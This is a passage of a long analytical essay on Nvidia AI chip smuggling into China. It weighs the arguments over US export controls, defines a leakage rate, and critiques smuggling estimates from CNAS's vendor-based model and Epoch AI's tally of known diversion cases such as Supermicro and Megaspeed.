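Some investigations may also have stalled for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Commerce Department agents were months into an inquiry into Megaspeed when Nvidia's general counsel emailed them asking for information and said Kessler had given permission. The department soon handed the case to the Justice Department to protect the inquiry from any appearance of interference, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The Justice Department is now conducting a criminal inquiry. In CBS News' *Lutnick,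 deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), unnamed insiders accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding smuggling investigations more broadly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, Gioino reports. If even some of this is right, the number of completed cases is a poor measure of how much smuggling investigators suspected.

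Weak detection explains the lack of proof equally well whether smugglers moved 20,000 chips or 500,000, so none of this is evidence for a high total.

### Who funds the research, and what officials want

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for a lot of work on the risks of advanced AI, funded Grunewald and Fist's paper. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and names its donors publicly. Both authors also work at other policy institutes, and their paper recommends a larger BIS budget and chips that can prove they are not in China. A high estimate strengthens the case for those proposals. But they published their model, so a sceptic can change the inputs and see how the total changes. Nvidia has offered nothing comparable to support its claim of "a drop in the bucket".

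Several of the other critics are also committed to export controls. McGuire worked on chips in the Biden administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, organised the November letter to the Justice Department, which McGuire signed.

Kessler's remark about the iceberg is hard to weigh because he has also asked Congress for more money. In June 2025 he told Congress that a bigger budget for BIS was a matter of national security, as Axios (2025) reported, and a year later he asked for enforcement funding to more than double, to $301 million. Suggesting that BIS misses most of the smuggling is embarrassing for the head of the agency, but it also helps him argue for a bigger budget.

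## Two views of what leakage means: futile controls or imperfect ones

Four days after Jensen Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of chip diversion, he told reporters there that "the export control was a failure". AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports his reasons, which were unrelated to smuggling: Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, and the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

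An estimate of the number of smuggled chips isn't enough to decide what the US government should do about them. Someone could think that the controls have failed even if nobody smuggles chips, or that they are well worth having even if smuggling is enormous.

### The case that the controls are futile

Critics of the controls have different reasons for thinking they can't work. Put together, their argument has five premises:

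1. Determined buyers get the chips they need. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from a London think tank, concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".
2. A ban raises the resale price, which rewards smugglers. Chatham House calls the trade lucrative and thinks it is growing.
3. Chinese companies can rent the chips abroad anyway. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who want to get round the limits on shipping chips.
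4. Chinese models stay close to the frontier regardless. "China's AI moves on with or without US chips," Huang told investors on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI", and that developers can cut costs in other ways.
5. The sales that American companies lose strengthen Huawei. On the same call, Huang said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position".

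The conclusion is that the controls cost the United States more than they achieve.

Few critics hold all of this. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with corporate supporters, comes closest. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the restrictions hasten China's rise. It takes Beijing's restrictions on H20 imports as a sign that the American ban had been having the effect China wanted.

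Other independent critics want to change or supplement the controls. Chatham House would keep them and add measures such as checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and argues for more public spending on chip research. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, asks for clearer definitions and for thresholds that adapt as the industry changes. These critics complain that the controls do too little or are badly drawn, but that doesn't imply the US would be better off without them.

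The premises also conflict. If smugglers delivered every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted, Huawei would have no protected market, because its customers would be using Nvidia's chips. Nvidia wouldn't have lost many sales either, since someone has to buy a chip from its supply chain before anyone can smuggle it. A milder version, in which the richest Chinese companies get American chips illegally or by renting and the rest buy from Huawei, is consistent. But in that case the controls are keeping American chips from many buyers.

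This conflict limits what we can conclude from leakage. Suppose the controls would be worth having if nothing leaked. As leakage rises, they deny China less, but Nvidia also loses fewer sales and fewer of its customers turn to Huawei. Leakage can make such a policy pointless, but it can make the policy harmful only if some drawbacks don't shrink as leakage rises. Some don't, such as the expense of enforcement and the profits that go to criminals. The largest may be the support Beijing gives its own chipmakers, because a government that fears being cut off will subsidise them however many chips smugglers bring in.

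High resale prices attract smugglers, but if they persist, they are also a sign that the ban is having some effect. Prices stay high only while chips are scarce or risky to supply. If smuggling became easy and plentiful, competition among smugglers would push the price down towards what Nvidia's ordinary customers pay.

### The case for enforcing leaky controls

Most defenders of the controls don't claim that the controls can stop every chip. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described export controls as a way "to impose costs on adversaries", quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but says they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

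A company with a fixed budget that must pay double for each chip gets half as many, and a company that is unwilling to break the law or unable to find a seller gets none. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer users served. If one chip in five gets through, the controls still stop the rest, and the obvious response is to try to stop the smuggled ones too.

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that the total supply of computing power matters because a country with more of it can train bigger models, support more AI companies, and let each model use more computing power on a question. The institute estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that to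 between 1.2 and 6.7 times. By this reasoning, smuggling matters because it reduces the American advantage, though it would have to be very large to eliminate it.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, takes this view. In 2026 he judged that smuggling was a big problem, but not big enough to make the controls ineffective. A defender of the controls quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* agrees, and adds that the United States could reduce smuggling "to negligible levels" by requiring technology that verifies where a chip is.

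Even Huang now accepts part of the reasoning for the controls, that the quantity of chips matters. One of the principles he gave the Senate in December 2026 was that, for the most advanced chips, America should "be able to access more of them than any other country". This doesn't commit him to the controls, since the United States could stay ahead just by buying more.

Defenders also have answers on renting, models and Huawei, of varying quality.

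Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that pushing Chinese companies towards worse hardware or foreign rental is "direct evidence of the strategic friction the controls were meant to impose". This is right about hardware but less convincing about rental, because a company that can easily rent as many good chips as it wants is not necessarily seriously inconvenienced.

The better answer is that governments can restrict renting too. The November 2026 rule does this for large quantities, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes an immediate reaction: data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. The paper also notes that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The premise that Chinese companies can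 rent anyway was largely true when critics made it, but it is now doubtful, and whether it holds will depend on how BIS handles licences.

CSIS's DeepSeek paper counters that DeepSeek's success mostly reflects a flaw in the first version of the controls, which let Nvidia sell the H800s that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. The paper also disputes that efficient algorithms make chips less important. Developers usually use the computing power they save to train better models, and American companies can adopt the same improvements and have more chips to run them on. A Chinese model that comes close to the frontier shows that its developer had enough computing power to train it, but not what the developer would have done with five times as much or how many customers the company can serve.

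The Huawei premise is harder to judge because it is about the long run. McGuire answers it well for the next few years. He calculates that even if Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, the total computing power of its output will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing will keep favouring domestic chips whatever Washington allows to be sold, so lifting the controls wouldn't win back the whole market.

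But Huawei has recovered from American restrictions before, and ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) credits state support and years of preparation. It estimates that American firms lost over $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024 because of the restrictions on Huawei, a figure that doesn't measure losses from the AI chip controls. Whether lost Chinese sales hurt Nvidia depends partly on whether it can sell the same chips to someone else. Lawfare discusses the objection that makers of advanced chips are already producing all they can, in which case Chinese demand would raise prices but not output.

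The defenders' argument is better than the critics' on the near term and unproven on the long term, but it can become impossible to refute. Defenders can say the controls are working if Chinese companies can't get chips, and if the companies smuggle or rent them, defenders can call that friction or a reason to enforce harder. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the controls are "alternately hailed one moment and vilified the next" because there is no clear measure of success. Enforcing harder makes sense only if it can reduce leakage at a reasonable cost, and defenders should be able to say how much leakage would change their minds.

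Enforcement may be able to do more. McGuire points out that companies can sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. One of these firms is Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur and, according to the New York Times, a primary supplier to Megaspeed. The government can close gaps like this by rewriting the rules, which doesn't require catching smugglers.

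### The leakage rate

A useful measure is the leakage rate, which is the computing power smuggled into China over some period divided by the amount Chinese buyers would have bought in that period without controls. A rate near zero means smuggling has barely weakened the controls, while a rate near 100% means smugglers have replaced almost everything the controls were supposed to stop.

People often confuse this with other ratios, and the difference can be huge. Take a made-up year in which Chinese companies would have bought 2 million H100e without controls. Smugglers deliver 200,000, and the companies lawfully buy another 300,000, mostly in Huawei's chips and weaker Nvidia ones. Nvidia sells 10 million H100e worldwide. The same 200,000 H100e is then:

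| Compared with | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide sales | 2% |
| What China would have bought without controls (the leakage rate) | 10% |
| What China acquired that year | 40% |

Nvidia could fairly describe the smuggled amount as tiny, even if a critic pointed out that it made up 40% of China's new computing power. That share is high mainly because the controls have kept China's total so low, and without any controls it would be zero.

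China can get more than 10% of the chips it wants even when the leakage rate is 10%. In the example, it acquired 500,000 H100e in all, a quarter of what it wanted. If its companies also rented 500,000 H100e abroad, they would have had access to half.

The leakage rate is hard to estimate because nobody can observe its denominator, what China would have bought without the controls. McGuire notes that China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so one could assume that it would have kept a similar share as Nvidia grew. Nvidia forecast on its May 2025 earnings call that China's market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion. Both figures are shaky, because the revenue share isn't specific to AI chips and the forecast comes from a company that was arguing for access to the market. Beijing might also have limited purchases itself, as it did with the H20. The less China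 would have bought, the higher the leakage rate for any given amount of smuggling.

### What a count of chips can settle

Higher estimates of smuggling make only one of the five premises clearly more plausible, the claim that determined buyers get what they need. Even that claim depends on who the buyer is. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) mentions a report on hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies sought advanced Nvidia chips. They may not have obtained them, but a military laboratory might need only a few hundred chips, and a leakage rate of 1% could be enough to supply it. An AI company that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands. So the controls could hold back China's AI industry even if they fail to keep chips from the military.

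The premise about renting concerns chips that never enter China. The premise about models could be true with hardly any smuggling, if developers made good use of legally obtained chips. More smuggling would weaken the premise about Huawei.

This is why both sides can use the same large number. In July 2025 Quartz cited the CNAS range for 2024 and concluded that the black market had made the debate over legal sales "largely academic". Grunewald and Fist, who produced that range, had concluded that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls and that the government should enforce them properly. Quartz's inference doesn't follow. Legal sales would matter a great deal if the true figure were 10,000 chips, the bottom of the range, and they would still matter at the top, because they add to what smugglers bring in, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) says of the H200.

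A low estimate of smuggling doesn't settle the question either. If smuggling really is "a drop in the bucket", the controls on shipments are doing what Congress was told they would do. That is awkward for Nvidia to argue while calling the controls a failure, so Nvidia would have to base its case on Huawei and lost sales.

The two sides disagree on four questions of fact. The first is how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The second is what share of China's computing power those chips make up, since the same number could be trivial or vital depending on what else China has. The third is whether buyers can assemble smuggled chips into clusters large enough to train leading models, or can only use them in scattered groups for inference. The fourth is what China still lacks because of the controls, after counting everything its companies smuggle, rent, buy legally and make at home.

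## Estimating the number from sellers inside China

The best-known estimate of smuggling, about 140,000 chips in 2024, comes mostly from multiplying the number of vendors in China selling banned chips by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had a fair idea of the number of vendors, but the sales per vendor are close to a guess. Depending on that guess, the total could be nearer 15,000 or nearer a million.

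### The forecasts of 2023

Researchers began estimating the number of smuggled chips before there was much smuggling. In early October 2023, Grunewald and Aird guessed in *AI chip smuggling into China* that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. BIS had not yet banned the A800 and H800, and Grunewald and Aird expected almost no smuggling if Nvidia could supply enough of those chips.

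They also forecast about 5,500 smuggled chips for 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 25,000. The forecast assumed that people with at least the tacit backing of the Chinese state would try to smuggle chips on a large scale, and that the US government would do nothing new to stop them.

The forecast combined two routes. In one, shell companies outside China place small orders with Nvidia's distributors and send the chips on. Grunewald and Aird started from the 21 distributors that Nvidia listed in ten likely countries, assumed that a shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, and got about 1,500 chips. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk, and divert most of the chips. They estimated about 14,000 chips for this route. The overall forecast was lower than that, partly because they suspected that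 large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

Three weeks later, CNAS published a paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist, which estimated that a concerted smuggling effort would likely bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Its even-odds estimate for 2024 was 12,500 chips. That is more than double what Grunewald and Aird expected for 2025, even though the two papers appeared in the same month and shared an author and much of their method. Very little evidence supported either estimate.

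Both central forecasts now look too low. By August 2024, reporters had learned of three deals involving about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Together these come to 9,200 chips, about three quarters of the 12,500 forecast for 2024 and well above the 5,500 forecast for the whole of 2025. If the smugglers were telling the truth, reporters would have to have found most of the trade for the forecasts to be right.

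### What reporters saw in 2024

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had counted more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were banned Nvidia chips, and had been in direct contact with 25 of them. Some offered whole eight-chip servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Many handled dozens of chips a month, which Semafor describes as too few for a tech giant but possibly enough for a start-up or a research institute. One courier, a student, was paid $600 to take six chips through Singapore customs.

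The New York Times found bigger deals a month later. Its reporters counted nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. According to the AI news site The Decoder, one trader showed the reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in April. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time.

Traders may exaggerate their sales, but the Times also had evidence about buyers. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations in China that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. Some were on a US blacklist for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories. The documents don't give a national total.

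Also in August, The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) described how an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, kept the servers there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff inspected them, and then shipped them to China.

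Grunewald and Fist, who used all this reporting for their estimate, write that six news outlets had found evidence "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips" smuggled in 2024. This is generous, because the three largest sales in those reports add up to 9,200 chips, so a total in the hundreds of thousands has to come from extrapolation. The closest thing to direct testimony for a number that large is a Chinese start-up founder's estimate, given to the Financial Times, that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. It is unclear how a single founder would know this, but if the estimate was right, smugglers brought in nearly all of those chips, because the H100 was never lawfully on sale there.

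### The marketplace listings

Grunewald and Fist also looked for vendors themselves. They ran automated searches on three Chinese sites: Baidu Tieba, a forum that people use as an informal market, and the shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao. They searched only for the H100 and H200, so none of the listings could be for older stock that was imported legally. After checking each result by hand, they had 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards.

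Some vendors on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. If each of the 57 server listings and 75 card listings represented the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. The paper rounds this to an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and warns that the data is "patchy and likely unreliable".

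The stock figures describe what a vendor had, but the calculation applies them to each listing. Grunewald and Fist say elsewhere that their searches found about as many vendors as the Journal had, around 70, so the average vendor had nearly two listings. Counting each vendor's stock once would cut the total to about 52,000. Brokers may also advertise chips they don't hold but think they could get, so several could be offering the same shipment.

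The paper treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems right. The number of chips on offer in December also isn't the number smugglers brought in during the year. By then, vendors could have sold several times as many chips as they had in stock, or very few.

### The 2024 model

Grunewald and Fist estimated the number for 2024 using a Monte Carlo simulation with two pathways, one starting from vendors inside China and the other from cloud companies abroad.

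The vendor-based estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the average number of chips a vendor sells in a month. It starts from the figure of about 70 vendors and assumes the true number could be half or double that, giving a 90% interval of 38 to 150. It puts average monthly sales between 17 and 1,000 chips per vendor.

Multiplying the middle of the sales range by the middle of the vendor range roughly reproduces the result. For ranges this wide, a suitable middle is the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. For sales per vendor, this is about 130 chips a month (nearly eight times 17, and about an eighth of 1,000), or about 1,565 a year. For the number of vendors, it is about 75. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 118,000 chips a year.

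The estimate depends heavily on how the midpoint of each range is calculated. Ordinary averages of the same ranges, 94 vendors selling about 508 chips a month each, give more than 570,000 chips a year. The simulation's median is close to the lower figure because the model assigns a low probability to very high sales.

The estimate for the cloud pathway uses the 2023 idea with larger numbers. It starts with roughly ten suitable cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumes that at most a quarter would risk smuggling, which gives between one and ten front companies. It also assumes that each front buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, because a bigger order would probably make the news, and diverts 40% to 99% of them, because a data centre with no customers and a tiny electricity bill would look suspicious. With middle values, about three companies each buy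 32,000 chips and divert 70% of them, for a total of about 70,000 smuggled chips.

In their simulation, Grunewald and Fist then assigned a 75% chance that only the vendor pathway was in use, a 20% chance that both pathways were, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong, which they represented with a wide scatter of other outcomes. The draws that add the cloud companies' chips to the vendors' sales raise the overall median from about 118,000 to about 140,000.

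Epoch AI, which later reused the vendor method in its own estimate, gives the model's 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

The estimate for the vendor pathway alone is about eighty times the 2023 forecast for the shell-company route. Some of the increase reflects real growth in the trade, but the authors also changed what they counted. The 2023 forecast started from distributors abroad and assumed that each shell company bought about 100 chips a year. The later model started from vendors in China, whose typical sales were about sixteen times larger.

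The later model probably overestimates the number slightly, because its vendor pathway covers all chips that vendors in China sell, however those chips left the lawful supply chain. If a front company in Malaysia diverts 10,000 chips and a vendor in Shenzhen sells them, a draw that includes both pathways counts them twice. The effect is small because only a fifth of the draws include both. Removing the cloud pathway would bring the median back to about 118,000.

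The median is at least physically possible. It equals 17,500 eight-chip servers, and Grunewald and Aird calculated that an Airbus A380 could carry about 550 H100 servers by weight. Smugglers could therefore have moved the year's supply in about 32 planeloads.

The top of the interval, 772,000 chips, is much harder to believe. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird cited a report that Nvidia planned to make 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If two thirds of the smuggled chips were H100s, as the CNAS model's assumed mix implies, smugglers would have taken between a quarter and a third of that planned output. Nvidia and the server makers would surely have noticed. The same calculation for the median gives about 5% or 6%, which is a lot but not absurd.

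### How much does a vendor sell?

Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor. If the average vendor were known to sell exactly 1,565 chips a year, the total would be between about 60,000 and 235,000, depending on the number of vendors. If there were known to be exactly 75 vendors, the total could still be anything from 15,000 to 900,000.

The paper is weakest here. Grunewald and Fist say that their collection of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year. Their model uses a range of 17 to 1,000 a month, and 17 a month is 204 a year. In other words, the average they drew from the reporting is the very bottom of the range they went on to model. With about 75 vendors, the total depends on sales as follows:

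| Assumed sales per vendor | Chips a year | Total for about 75 vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Average that Grunewald and Fist drew from news reports | 204 | 15,000 |
| Three dozen a month, as one reading of the Journal's "dozens" | 432 | 33,000 |
| Middle of the modelled range | 1,565 | 118,000 |
| Top of the modelled range | 12,000 | 900,000 |

The authors had reasons for choosing a higher estimate. Some single deals were ten or twenty times larger than 200 chips, and some vendors reported monthly orders in the hundreds. They also thought reporters might have missed larger, more professional smugglers. But they acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, which suggests that the typical vendor sells less than the press coverage implies.

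Still, a total of 15,000 looks too low. The three big deals alone would make up about 60% of it. Reporters look for the biggest deals, but they spoke to only a few dozen sellers, and those conversations are very unlikely to have uncovered most of a national black market. Traders also told the Times that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, so one such order would exceed the supposed yearly average for a seller.

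The marketplace listings suggest the same. Even after correcting for vendors with two listings, the average claimed stock is about 745 chips. Someone selling 200 a year would need almost four years to sell that many, and it makes little sense to hold such expensive hardware for so long while newer chips come out. So these vendors were exaggerating their stock, selling many more than 200 chips a year, or both.

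The total also depends on whether 200 is a true average or only what an ordinary vendor sells, because a few very large vendors can greatly raise the average. As a made-up example, suppose 70 vendors sell 200 chips a year each and five sell 10,000 each. The ordinary vendors account for 14,000 chips and the large ones for 50,000, so the total is 64,000 even though nearly every vendor sells 200. If ten of the 75 vendors were large instead of five, the total would be 113,000, close to the middle of the CNAS vendor pathway.

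So about ten vendors, each moving 10,000 chips a year, would roughly account for the CNAS median. At the $50,000 per chip that the appliance company paid, each vendor would have had annual sales of around $500 million. The 2024 reporting doesn't identify ten vendors of that size. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that a vendor called Gate of the Era had handled almost $400 million of chips in about three months, while the H20 was banned. This shows that such vendors can exist, but not how many there were in 2024.

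Together, the press reports make it quite likely that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. They are compatible with 140,000, but they don't justify much confidence that the number was above 100,000.

### Vendors who don't exist and vendors nobody can see

The number of vendors is less uncertain, but it could be too high or too low. It would be too high if some vendors had no chips to sell or ran several online shops. Grunewald and Fist say the Journal verified 25 of the 70 distributors. If only those 25 were genuine, and each sold the model's middle value of 1,565 chips a year, the total would be about 39,000 chips a year. The model's interval of 38 to 150 vendors gives very little weight to a count as low as 25.

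The same chips can also pass through several sellers. Most of the Chinese sellers reporters interviewed said they worked with multiple distributors. If an importer sells 500 chips to a wholesaler, who sells them to a shop, who sells them to a user, three businesses can each truthfully report selling 500. The model multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor and doesn't adjust for these resales.

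Some of the chips may not have been smuggled. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, and a vendor offering those in 2024 might have been reselling equipment that an old data centre had bought lawfully. If every A100 in the estimate had been bought lawfully, the median would fall to about 93,000.

All of these errors would make the estimate too high, but leaving out vendors and buyers who never advertise would make it too low. A business that supplies thousands of chips to a few regular customers doesn't need a shop on Taobao, and it could lose its suppliers if it attracted publicity. A company that wants thousands of chips can also import them itself. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips go through the market that reporters can observe, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. At the central figure, counting the hidden chips would raise an estimate based on vendors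 by about a fifth. But Epoch AI has no direct evidence for the 82% figure, and such evidence would be hard to get.

Grunewald and Fist expected their numbers to understate how difficult smuggling is, because they had focused on how it could succeed. That is a good reason to lower the estimate. How much to lower it depends mostly on the large vendors, since missing one that sells 10,000 chips a year matters as much as wrongly counting fifty that sell 200 each. Counting online shops is a poor way to find such large vendors. Their orders are easier to notice outside China, where they have to buy the chips. The appliance company's order was so big that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, and the broker had to rent a data centre to get through it.

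## Estimating the number from known diversion cases

Smuggling thousands of servers into China requires buying them elsewhere first, and purchases that large leave invoices and shipping records and occasionally lead to an indictment. Epoch AI based its April 2026 estimate mainly on this kind of evidence. It listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, cut the total modestly because some allegations may be wrong or exaggerated, and then raised it about fourfold because investigators have probably missed most of the smuggling. The result therefore depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling remains undetected.

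### Twelve cases, two of which matter

| Alleged diverter | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees and a contractor | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
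| Three smaller cases | 466 | 147 |

Epoch AI puts the total at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e (the entries are rounded, so they don't add up exactly). Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 83% of the chips and 89% of the H100e. Their share of the H100e is higher because they are the only cases with Blackwell chips. The other ten cases come to only about 30,000 H100e, so the total depends mostly on whether the figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed are right.

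The Megaspeed entry is weaker than the Supermicro entry, for which prosecutors have described in detail how the servers got to China. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips Nvidia couldn't find when it audited the company, and Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them. The Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026).

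### The Supermicro case

The alleged scheme ran through a firm in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, told Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

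When Supermicro's compliance staff came to inspect Company-1's warehouse in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. They staged thousands of these in all. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, they say only that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China, because it had nowhere to store or use so many.

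*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, cites people familiar with the matter who identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company that had announced one small data centre. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of anything. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A little-known company with one small site can't have been running them all.

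That doesn't prove every server went to China. Some could have stayed in warehouses or gone to other customers, and a source told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several suppliers of AI servers to Siam AI, a Thai cloud company. But import records broadly support this account. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply after Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, then rose again in April and May 2025. Some of the servers allegedly went to Alibaba, which denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

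The $510 million is about a fifth of two years' purchases, and it moved in roughly three weeks. Those weeks are a poor guide to the normal pace, because buyers and smugglers both had good reason to hurry. The US government had just restricted the H20 and was preparing to require permits for chip sales to Thailand, a plan it later dropped.

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the number of chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from the dollar value, assuming that half the chips were B200s. In its smaller cases, an H100 costs about $25,000, which implies about $37,500 for a B200. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy either 100,000 H100s or about 67,000 B200s, which are equivalent to 167,000 H100s. The mix of chips therefore affects the estimate, but less than the number of servers that reached China does.

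Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw and Chang have pleaded not guilty. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro.

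Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. In August 2026 the company said an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

Sun's plea is very strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish that the whole $2.5 billion reached China. Among the smaller cases, the figure for Hao Global comes from a plea deal, while the chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, has pleaded not guilty.

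### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first discounts the known cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips. It also multiplies the amounts by a factor with a median of 80% to allow for inaccurate reporting. Then it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that investigators or journalists have found.

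A simplified version of the estimate uses only the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro total is about 106,000 H100e, and half of the Megaspeed total is about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, which brings the sum to 191,000, and 80% of that is 153,000. If a quarter of all diversion is known, the total is 153,000 divided by 0.25, or about 612,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a lower median of 530,000.

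Changing only the detection rate produces very different totals. The last column compares the hidden part with the Supermicro case, which contributes about 85,000 H100e after the reductions:

| Detection rate | Total H100e | Still hidden | Undiscovered schemes the size of Supermicro's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 | 16 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 | 5 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 | 1 |
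| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 | Half of one |

The totals at 10% and 80% are close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. So this input accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the doubts about particular cases add fairly little.

Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used figures closer to the footnote's, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the low total in the simplified version from 191,000 to 255,000.

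There is no direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch AI based its median on research into other crimes, which puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks these crimes are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from the records. This is roughly what happened with Supermicro, where a single investigation uncovered two years of purchases.

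The comparison is still loose, because nobody can inspect a random sample of servers in China the way tax authorities audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much they usually miss. Fraud detection rates may also measure the share of offenders caught, while Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled computing power detected. Large schemes are presumably easier to find than small ones, so if investigators have found a quarter of the schemes, including most of the large ones, they may have found well over half of the chips.

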